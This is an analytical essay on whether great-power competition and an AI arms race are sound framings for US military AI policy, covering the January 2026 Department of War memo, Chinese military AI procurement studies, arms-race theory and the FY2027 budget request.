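# Is great-power competition the right framing for military AI policy?

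## What "great-power competition" and "AI race" mean in defence policy

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and the ministries that run them. Since about 2017, American officials have justified much of their work on it as part of a contest with rival states, above all China, and they mostly use two phrases to do so. Great-power competition is the view that rivalry among the strongest states, today mainly the United States, China and Russia, should organise security policy. An AI race is a stronger idea, a contest of speed that one country wins and the others lose. Officials easily move from one idea to the other, but two countries can compete for decades without either winning, and can make agreements along the way, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

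### What armed forces use AI for

The best-known use is finding targets. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes its Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in real time, so an officer can look at one picture with likely vehicles already marked instead of watching several feeds at once.

Several other examples come from the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Open Arsenal, an intelligence analysis project, aims to cut from years to hours the time needed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into a weapon that defeats it. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision) to advise commanders on decisions ranging from campaign planning to a single strike. GenAI.mil, a website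 for office work, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial AI models.

Drones are another field. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists AI-powered swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another so that each no longer needs its own pilot. In cyber operations, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. It ended in August 2025.

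These uses have little in common beyond the underlying methods, and several don't involve weapons. A country could easily be ahead in one and behind in another. Nobody can say who is ahead in military AI without first choosing a measure, and choosing one is a large part of framing the issue.

### What a policy framing does

A policy framing is a description of a problem that determines what counts as relevant to solving it before detailed argument begins. Officials who adopt one are choosing a rival, a measure of success and the downsides they will accept, often without realising it.

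Project Maven, the Pentagon's early programme for analysing drone video, shows that what military AI has to achieve depends on the rival. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* reported in 2018 that the Pentagon first used Maven's algorithms against ISIS, an armed group whose own aircraft were cheap commercial drones. The software only had to work, because nobody needed to worry that ISIS would field better algorithms first. If the rival is China, the software also has to be better than China's or ready sooner.

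The framing also changes which drawbacks officials weigh. Suppose testers find that a target-recognition model confuses ambulances with army trucks in snow, and that a fix will take six months. An official who thinks of the model as a tool for soldiers will ask how often the present method makes the same mistake, while one who reads the same report but thinks of the model as an entry in a race will count six months lost to China.

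Comparisons with older technologies also influence policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that the comparison has produced proposals both for a new Manhattan Project and for an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that people who declare an arms race usually want more spending, a way to attack the incumbents, or measures to reduce a danger they fear. The last group includes campaigners for restraint. These motives don't show that the claim of a race is false.

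### From strategic competition to a race

Competition with other great powers became central to US strategy under the first Trump administration. Its 2017 National Security Strategy, the document in which a president sets out broad aims abroad, treated competition with Russia and China as the main foreign policy problem, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s new national security strategy* (2025). Rebecca Lissner, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy*, writes that this document and the accompanying defence strategy changed the direction of US strategy.

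The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) is milder than its reputation. Its standard phrase is "long-term, strategic competition". It says that competition between states has replaced terrorism as the primary concern, and names China and Russia as the priorities. AI appears in a list of new technologies, along with hypersonics and biotechnology, and in a short paragraph on autonomous systems. The strategy defines success as a favourable balance of power in several regions, which a country maintains and never finally wins. It offers cooperation from a position of strength, and describes its most far-reaching aim as a military relationship with China based on transparency and non-aggression. It also recognises that much of the new technology will come from commercial firms, so rivals will get it too, which remains a problem.

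Over the next three years AI became more prominent in defence policy. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, observed that as the idea of great-power competition took hold in Washington again, AI had come to be described as a race, much as Americans had once worried about Soviet and then Japanese technology. Congress had by then created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or to compete in the AI era, and they wanted its armed forces ready for AI by 2025. They still recommended talks with Russia and China, and in particular wanted both countries to commit, as the United States had, to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear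 weapons.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan, whose signatories include Marco Rubio as national security adviser, says that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the military benefits, and that the country must win this race as it won the space race. The comparison is strange because the space race had a clear finish, whereas the size of an ecosystem is a matter of degree and the order can change from year to year. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, read the plan as treating AI as a winner-take-all contest between great powers, with China as the main adversary, and counted about 19 non-binding recommendations that name the Defense Department.

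The wider doctrine then dropped the phrase "great power competition", which does not appear in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December. The closest phrase is "great power jockeying", which the strategy describes, in its pages on the Middle East, as having replaced superpower competition. The strategy also rejects global domination as an American goal and refers instead to balances of power. In Brookings' *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, Scott Anderson described the theme's disappearance as a departure from both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and Steven Pifer called the treatment of Russia a repudiation of Trump's 2017 strategy.

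It is hard to tell how much of this is a change in policy and how much is a change in vocabulary. The section on Asia still uses the term "strategic competition", makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, and lists AI and autonomous systems among the fields that will decide the future of military power. Patricia Kim, another of the Brookings contributors, found the language on Asia largely familiar. Chatham House cautions that such strategies are public messages and instructions to officials, and do not constrain the president. The older vocabulary also remains in use inside the Pentagon, where the National Defense University was still describing a "fully acknowledged strategic competition" among the great powers in a text from NDU Press (2026).

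Five weeks after the National Security Strategy appeared, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War memo on AI. In it he calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future, and at one point an "AI arms race". He ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend, and he measures success by how quickly the department learns, updates its systems and adopts new ones. The unclassified text names no rival country and sets no end point for the race. The race framing therefore no longer depends on the doctrine it grew out of, and an official can now argue for moving fast on military AI without believing that great-power rivalry should organise the rest of policy.

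### How Chinese officials describe the contest

Chinese official texts vary with the audience. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) mainly for ministries and provincial governments. The plan calls AI a new focus of international competition, urges the country to build a first-mover advantage, and sets a goal for China to become a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is close to the American language, though most of the plan concerns the economy.

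The Chinese government changes its emphasis when it writes for foreign readers. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that AI and other new technologies were changing military competition among states, and accused the United States of provoking that competition. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms-control conference that asked all countries, especially the major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

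China was also competing, though the position paper alone would suggest otherwise. Defense One reported in 2018 that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, was pursuing drone swarms and software to help submarine commanders make decisions. Both governments think AI matters greatly to military power, but they disagree about who started the competition, and each presents its own programme as a response to the other's.

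### The security dilemma

Both could be sincere. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how the steps one state takes to make itself safer can make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and everybody may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight.

Suppose countries A and B each fear an attack but plan none. A buys software that picks out B's mobile missile launchers in satellite images, because A's generals want early warning. B's generals notice that the same software would let A destroy the launchers in a surprise attack. They can't be sure what A intends, so they plan for the worse case by buying similar software and shortening the time they allow for a decision to launch. A's generals see that B is now prepared to launch sooner, and take this as proof that they were right to worry. Both countries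 have spent money and are in more danger than before.

Jervis held that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Whether AI favours the attacker is disputed. Defensive software is clearly hard to tell from offensive software, because the same program may both warn of an attack and aim a first strike.

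The security dilemma applies only to states that mainly want security, and much of the disagreement about China is over whether it is such a state. If B does intend to attack, A has read the situation correctly and restraint would be a mistake. A security dilemma also does not always produce an arms race, a term that scholars such as Michael Wallace reserve for abnormally fast build-ups on both sides.

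### Four claims in one phrase

"We are in an AI race with China" sounds like a single claim. It usually bundles four:

1. The rivals are building up their military AI against each other.
2. Whoever gets ahead will keep a lasting advantage.
3. Speed is worth what it costs in safety.
4. Agreement with the rival is impractical.

American officials assert some of these claims more openly than others. Hegseth's January 2026 memo is explicit about both the military build-up and the case for speed, and the White House assumed that leading brings an advantage when it wrote that the largest AI ecosystem would reap the benefits. Officials mostly do not say outright that agreement is impractical. The memo does not mention agreeing limits with a rival, and the Action Plan's chapter on diplomacy covers exports to allies, chip controls and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies.

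It is possible to accept only some of these claims. Pascal and Hwang thought it worth paying to stay ahead of rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI, and in the same article they called for official talks with China and Russia. The claims also depend on one another. If a lead disappears within months, fielding an unreliable system to get it is much harder to justify. If the build-up comes from a security dilemma, both sides would gain from limits, so it matters a good deal whether limits are achievable. The four claims are tested separately below.

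The framing also affects whom a government asks to build its systems. Policymakers who have the Manhattan Project in mind will think of a state programme, while those who measure success by speed will go to the companies that already have the best models. Hegseth did the latter when he proposed to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. In 2018 the Department of Defense, planning for a long competition, also wanted new partnerships with small companies, start-ups and universities.

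## The case for treating military AI as a race

In the AI Action Plan, the White House argued that economic strength in AI leads to military strength. The reasoning seems to be that private companies build the best models, and the armed forces of the country with the strongest companies can buy from them. On this view, if a president let the industry fall behind, the armed forces would fall behind too.

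Pentagon officials add that China is building military AI, and that the side that decides faster wins battles, so a slow military can't deter an attack. They say the Pentagon is too large to speed up by itself and needs a rival to push it. They also see no sense in holding back when nobody can check that China is doing the same.

### What the Chinese military wants to buy

When the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants software from a company it has not worked with before, it often publishes a request for proposals, a notice that describes the product and invites bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers ran keyword searches and a language model over a larger set of procurement documents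 and used the model to translate the ones it picked out. They then read a large subset, referring to the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most drones and robots for later papers.

The PLA requested AI in every domain the CSET researchers examined. One notice was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, or for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many concerned the sea, especially submarines, and included requests for software to recognise a submarine from sonar, help torpedoes home in, and predict the layers of water temperature that affect how sound travels. The researchers connect these requests with American submarines, which could play a large part in a war over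 Taiwan. They also think the PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions because it doubts its own officers' judgement.

The two findings that matter most for the race argument are that the PLA seems to be targeting US strengths, especially in undersea warfare and space, and that it is in a hurry. Many notices gave the supplier only three to six months, usually for a small sum, which suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail.

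The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. A request shows what somebody in the PLA wanted, but not that the product worked or that any unit uses it. All the documents are unclassified, and none is for a major weapon. The definition of "AI-related" is broad, including data collection and hardware that might support AI. For space and cyber, the researchers included doubtful cases, so some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withheld the references because the material is sensitive, so anyone who wants to check a particular example has to write to them.

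The study also gives no year-to-year trend and no matching count of American requests for comparison, and it notes that other militaries want AI for tracking ships too. It is therefore good evidence that China is building military AI, but weaker evidence that it is doing so unusually fast.

In April 2026, as Congress prepared to discuss tighter export controls on chips, two of the three researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published a follow-up, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They reported hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls. The PLA also wants commercial models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. One unit asked for a DeepSeek model to run a system commanding groups of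 unmanned vehicles, and another, in Anhui Province, wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and practise "intelligent attack".

This gives the Action Plan's reasoning some support from the Chinese side. If the PLA takes its models from Chinese companies, whatever helps those companies also helps the PLA, though how much is unclear. Sixteen chips are enough to run a large model but far too few to train a frontier one. Many of the notices require Chinese technology, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA can't risk relying on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they can't determine the scale of use from their documents.

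### Faster decisions and deterrence

Military officers often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A force that completes the loop faster acts on fresh information while its opponent is still reacting to the last move. Software can shorten most of the loop by sorting images, matching targets to weapons and drafting options. According to Probasco and colleagues, the American and Chinese militaries are both experimenting with AI for this purpose.

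In WTOP's *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might not be able to pick out by eye. In a later interview, reported in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, he put the time at two minutes. He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

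The argument that speed deters attack also depends on what Chinese commanders expect, because deterrence works by convincing a rival that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. McFaul and Bresnick write that many Chinese strategists believe the force that is better at developing and adopting AI will have the advantage in future wars. If Chinese commanders believe this and also think China is ahead, they may be more willing to attack, even if they are wrong about both. This is probably the strongest form of the argument, because it doesn't depend on AI being as useful in battle as its promoters claim.

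But Michael's examples are hypothetical, and he picked easy ones. He called an autonomous response to a missile in space low-risk because the missile is heading straight at the defender and has no civilians near it. When an army chooses targets in a city, the slow part may be finding out who is in a building, and software that produces more candidate buildings per hour doesn't help with that. Most decisions in a war also take days, unlike a missile intercept, and an army that makes them in minutes may just make the wrong ones sooner.

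Deterrence also depends on the rival reading your signals correctly. The PLA is asking for software that uses news and social media to predict what foreign governments are about to do. If Chinese leaders come to rely on it, Probasco and colleagues argue, the United States will need new ways to make its warnings understood. Speed would not help with that and might well make it harder.

### A rival to push the bureaucracy

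The third step is about Washington more than Beijing. In a large organisation, officials who approve new systems have good reasons to refuse. A security officer who lets an insecure system onto the network may lose her job, but nobody blames her if a system arrives a year late. Naming a rival gives these officials a reason to consider the harm that delay can do.

Hegseth has explicitly used the race framing to push the department to move faster. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he said the department would now treat slow contracting, security approvals and testing as "operational risks", as Lopez reported for the department in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Michael has told the department to match the pace of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's release on its AI strategy. The CSET researchers argue more gently that the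 PLA's short deadlines should push the Pentagon to reform its own buying.

There is some evidence for this. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that 1.7 million had since used GenAI.mil. That is fast adoption for an organisation of three million people.

It is less clear that China had much to do with it. Workers everywhere took up the same tools over the same period, most of them with no rival great power to worry about. The ChatGPT version on GenAI.mil is meant for document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, and people would want help with that work even without a race with Beijing. Project Maven was first used against ISIS, so a pressing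 war can drive adoption as well as a great-power rival can.

### Restraint that nobody can check

Pentagon officials have rejected a pause in AI development at least twice, for much the same reason. In May 2023, the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, flatly rejected calls for a six-month halt (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, replied that "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

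Suppose the United States and China both promise to stop work on AI for targeting for a year. Cheating would be hard to detect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a targeting model is a file on a server, in a data centre that may also serve a bank. If both countries keep the promise, both are safer. If China cheats, the United States loses a year and may not find out until a war starts. Cautious officials in both countries therefore plan for the other side to cheat, and the promise does little to restrain either.

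This is a good argument against stopping alone, but few of the people calling for a slowdown seem to want that. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. To answer him, Stanley would have to show that no workable check exists, and the phrase "unilateral disarmament" does not address that question. Probasco and colleagues also think binding commitments between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but they still recommend talks on how each side uses decision software, which they hope will lead to technical standards and norms.

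Stanley said in the same remarks that the American technology sector is ahead and will stay ahead. If he is right, a short pause would set the United States back less than his warning implies. He could reply that the lead exists only because nobody has paused, but that would mean the lead is rather fragile.

### Fearing AI and still wanting democracies to lead

Some people accept the race for nearly the opposite reason from Hegseth's. They think very capable AI could escape human control or help a government keep power permanently, and they conclude that democracies should build it first.

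Amodei is the best-known example. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from rivals. The coalition would use this advantage militarily and share it with countries that agreed to stop competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related safety argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024): a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to slow down and check its systems at the dangerous moment, while a country nearly level with its rival can't.

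This version improves on Hegseth's because it includes a purpose for the lead, but more has to go right for it to work. The lead must be large enough to give some of it up, the people holding it must be willing to do so, and the effort to get ahead must not speed up the rival or use up the safety margin. Critics of racing focus on the last condition.

Amodei's conduct shows how the position works in practice. His company sold its Claude models to the Pentagon, where they became deeply embedded in classified systems, but refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By September 2026 he was also asking the industry to slow down. These views are compatible, but Pentagon officials clearly found the combination hard to accept.

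### The January 2026 memorandum

In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued orders that treat military AI as a race. He summarized the approach as "speed wins" and gave nearly every instruction a deadline.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are at the centre of the plan. Three of them, Agent Network, Open Arsenal and GenAI.mil, appeared in the previous section. The others are Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI; Ender's Foundry, for simulation; Enterprise Agents, for office work; and Project Grant, an intelligence project that is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic, though it is unclear exactly what that means. Each has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary. Each had six months, until early July, to give a first demonstration with the people who would use it. Every military department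 and command also had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own, and the Pentagon's AI office ranks all the projects by speed and impact.

Hegseth also wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The logic is that if models improve every few months, an army that takes a year to approve one will always be using an old one. But 30 days leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in military work that its maker never tested it on.

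A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive the department's own rules, but not laws passed by Congress. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the barriers to progress, along with contracts, hiring and security approvals. An office that refuses to hand over data must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review. Suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

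Hegseth also ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk. Read charitably, this is common sense, because every weapon has faults and a soldier with an imperfect tool may be safer than one with none. But he applies the same ranking to all seven projects. A mistake by GenAI.mil usually means that somebody has to correct a document, while Agent Network extends to "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, where a mistake can kill people.

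Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Commanders at war accept flawed equipment because soldiers are dying for lack of it. In peacetime, the harm from waiting is a guess about a future war, so officials can easily make it as large as they like. Hegseth's defenders can fairly point out that the United States was fighting Iran by March, so officials did not have to guess far ahead.

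### What the department has delivered

GenAI.mil is the clearest success. About 500,000 of its 1.7 million users are on it nearly every day, according to a talk by Mazol reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A day or two later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since the department had already announced 1.7 million at the end of August. Both figures count people logging in. Hegseth had also asked for measures of impact on missions, which are harder to produce and more relevant to any race.

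The department has been slower at adding models. In January Hegseth said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived on 31 August together with ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. For more than eight months before that, the site's only commercial models were Google's. The department aims to add each new model within 30 days, but Grok took more than seven months from Hegseth's announcement.

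Agent Network appeared in late June, within the six-month limit. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence systems and give commanders options within seconds, while humans still decide on targets. The system had yet to undergo testing and operational evaluation, so it was not yet a finished product. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

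The AI office picked 25 companies from 133 submissions for a Swarm Forge trial in Florida from 22 to 26 June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). A lack of similar announcements about other projects would not show that they have stalled, particularly as two of the seven projects are intelligence work.

Getting AI onto classified networks has been harder. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil at every level of classification, but in September Mazol still described the secret and top-secret versions as forthcoming. On 27 October Michael asked an advisory board to study how commercial AI could get onto classified networks, including whether one security approval could serve several parts of the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to speed up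 such shared approvals.

Commercial AI was already running on some classified systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The government still cut Anthropic off over the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, and Trump gave six months to phase Claude out. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a department that cared only about speed would not have dropped a model its commanders were using in a war.

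Computing power may turn out to be the tightest limit. Stanley told the September conference that the department didn't have enough and needed to match the size of each model to its job. That advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with an order to give everyone the latest model.

### Which steps rest on evidence

The first step has the best support. The PLA's notices show that it wants AI soon for many kinds of warfare, often with American forces in mind. The department's figures show that a huge bureaucracy can adopt office AI quickly, but they don't show that fear of China was the cause.

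The rest of the case is still mostly assumption. Officials use scenarios to argue that faster decision-making is a deterrent, but scenarios can't show how Chinese commanders would react. War games between units with and without Agent Network, scored on mistakes as well as speed, would be a good start. Officials also tend to assert that limits on military AI can't be verified. This is plausible for software, but they should compare specific ways of checking.

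The case also depends on the assumption that a lead now will still matter later, which its proponents rarely argue for. Hegseth opens the memorandum by stating that the United States already leads its adversaries in military use of AI, but he offers no comparison to support this.

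## The case that it is a competition but not an arms race

Some researchers accept most of what Hegseth says about rivalry with China but think "arms race" is the wrong name for it. Heather Roff, a political scientist, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the term "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, quoted her and argued the point at greater length in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He wants the United States to keep adopting military AI and to shape the competition to reduce its harm.

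Scharre was responding to a phrase that was already common. In 2015 a group of AI researchers had warned of a global AI arms race, and in 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said there might be an arms race but the United States was not yet in it.

### A technology like electricity

AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre compares to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and most of its uses have nothing to do with war. A missile, by contrast, has one use, and an army can count how many its rival owns. Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and that early adopters could gain a great deal. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. China's share of the world's manufacturing fell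 from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

Officials who fear China have some reason to conclude from those figures that falling behind is a disaster. But the British got ahead by putting machines into mills and mines over several decades, not through military spending, and their military power came from the wealth this produced. A defence ministry controls very little of that process. If AI works the same way, the Pentagon's budget is a small part of the contest. Scharre expects the larger long-run gains from AI to come from civilian uses.

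### Wallace's definition

Scharre takes his test for an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*, which is still a common starting point on the subject. Wallace defines an arms race as involving "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of ...". The growth must come from the pressure of the rivalry, not from unrelated domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other's.

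According to Wallace, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. By that standard, a country that buys new technology to keep up with a rival is not in an arms race unless its total military spending also grows that fast. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none, but Scharre finds that most of them look for an unusually fast build-up.

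The label matters because Wallace used it to predict wars. He scored each of 99 disputes by multiplying the two countries' growth rates in military spending, smoothed over time, so that the score would be high only when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. If that pattern held today, calling the American and Chinese build-ups an arms race would imply that a serious dispute between the two countries would probably end in war.

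Wallace's finding that disputes are far more likely to end in war when the rivals are in an arms race probably doesn't hold so strongly. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) recounts how critics attacked both his scoring and his choice of disputes. In one of Sample's tallies, which used other measures, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race ended in war (26 percent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). That difference is still a reason to worry.

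### Scharre's figure for 2020

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on capability and interdependence, but not on spending. He cited an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research service, that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. He acknowledged that this was a crude figure, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Private companies spend far more on AI, but hardly any of that money goes into weapons.

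This argument has a gap, because Wallace measured how fast total military spending grows, while Scharre measured how much of the total goes to AI. AI spending could be a tiny share of the total and still double every year. But at 0.7 percent of the budget, it could not have been pushing up the total in 2020. Even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI research the next year, that alone would have raised the defence budget by less than one percent. It remains to check in the current figures whether total spending is growing abnormally and whether AI is a large enough part of it to be the reason.

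### The 2027 request

For US fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for money in two parts. One is the regular annual budget, and the other depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. Republicans had used it the year before to add about $150 billion for defence.

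The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $1,100 billion in the regular part of the budget and $350 billion in the reconciliation part. It also shows how the drone money is split between the two, which most news coverage did not. The 2026 drone figures below are what the Pentagon sought that year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

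| | 2026 | 2027, full request | Change | 2027, regular budget only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole defence budget | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 | +44% | 1,100.0 | +9% |
| Autonomous systems | 13.4 | 54.0 | +303% | 14.8 | +10% |
| Counter-drone systems | 3.1 | 20.6 | +565% | 6.2 | +100% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0.2259 | 54.6 | 242 times | about 1 | 4 times |

The best-known comparison is between the $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 and the $53.6 billion requested for a programme called Drone Dominance in 2027, which is four times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Drone Dominance includes $14.4 billion for shooting drones down, and the 2026 figure excludes that kind of spending. The other $39.2 billion all depends on reconciliation, which requires a separate bill. The department also requested $14.8 billion for autonomous systems in the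 regular 2027 budget, bringing the comparable total to $54.0 billion. The 2027 request is therefore still about four times the 2026 one, but without the reconciliation bill the increase is from $13.4 billion to $14.8 billion, or about 10 percent.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, had $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion. This is the most startling of the figures but also the least useful. Most of the $54.6 billion is Drone Dominance money, so adding the two together would count it twice. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, about $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The group was also less than a year old when it got its first budget, so almost any serious funding would have been a huge increase.

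The department also calls Drone Dominance a multi-year investment, and DAWG would have up to five years to commit the money. If officials spread the $39.2 billion evenly, it would add $7.8 billion a year to the regular $14.8 billion, for a total of $22.6 billion. That would be 69 percent more than in 2026, which is still very fast growth but far from a quadrupling.

There is no longer-term trend to compare it with, because the 2026 budget was the first with a separate line for autonomy, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 request also assumed a reconciliation bill, so some of the $13.4 billion may also have been one-time money. The department's own documents differ slightly on what $20.6 billion of the 2027 request covers. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* slides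 list it for autonomous systems outside Drone Dominance, while the Overview Book lists it for counter-drone work. The Overview Book is probably right, because its parts add up.

The budget line for AI in the narrower sense also covers the networks that link sensors to commanders. The department asked for $58.5 billion for this line, or 4.0 percent of the full request. Of this, $46 billion would pay for government-owned computing centres, again through reconciliation. Without them the line is $12.5 billion, or 1.1 percent of the regular budget. Bloomberg Government's figure of 0.7 percent for 2020 covers only research and development, so the comparison is loose, but outside the reconciliation bill the share does not seem to have changed much.

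### Hegseth's $50 billion

In October 2026 Hegseth said at the Association of the United States Army's conference that the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Military Times reported that this was separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. If that were correct, the Pentagon would be asking for more than $100 billion for drones, and the case for calling this an arms race would be much stronger.

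It is almost certainly the same money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) itemises the $350 billion reconciliation request, including all $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. That item is part of a $102.5 billion section on new technology, which also contains $46 billion for computing, $2.4 billion for a classified deterrence programme and $500 million for Hegseth's Pace-Setting Projects. There is no second drone line he could have meant. He also called the money a one-time investment, and in April the department's acting comptroller, its chief financial officer, had described the whole reconciliation request in nearly the same words. No official seems to have publicly confirmed that the two are the same, so a new request remains possible, but nothing in the budget suggests one.

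### What Congress is offering

By November the reconciliation bill was in serious trouble. Trump pressed the Senate to pass it immediately, but little time remained before Democrats took control in Congress (Defense Daily, *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

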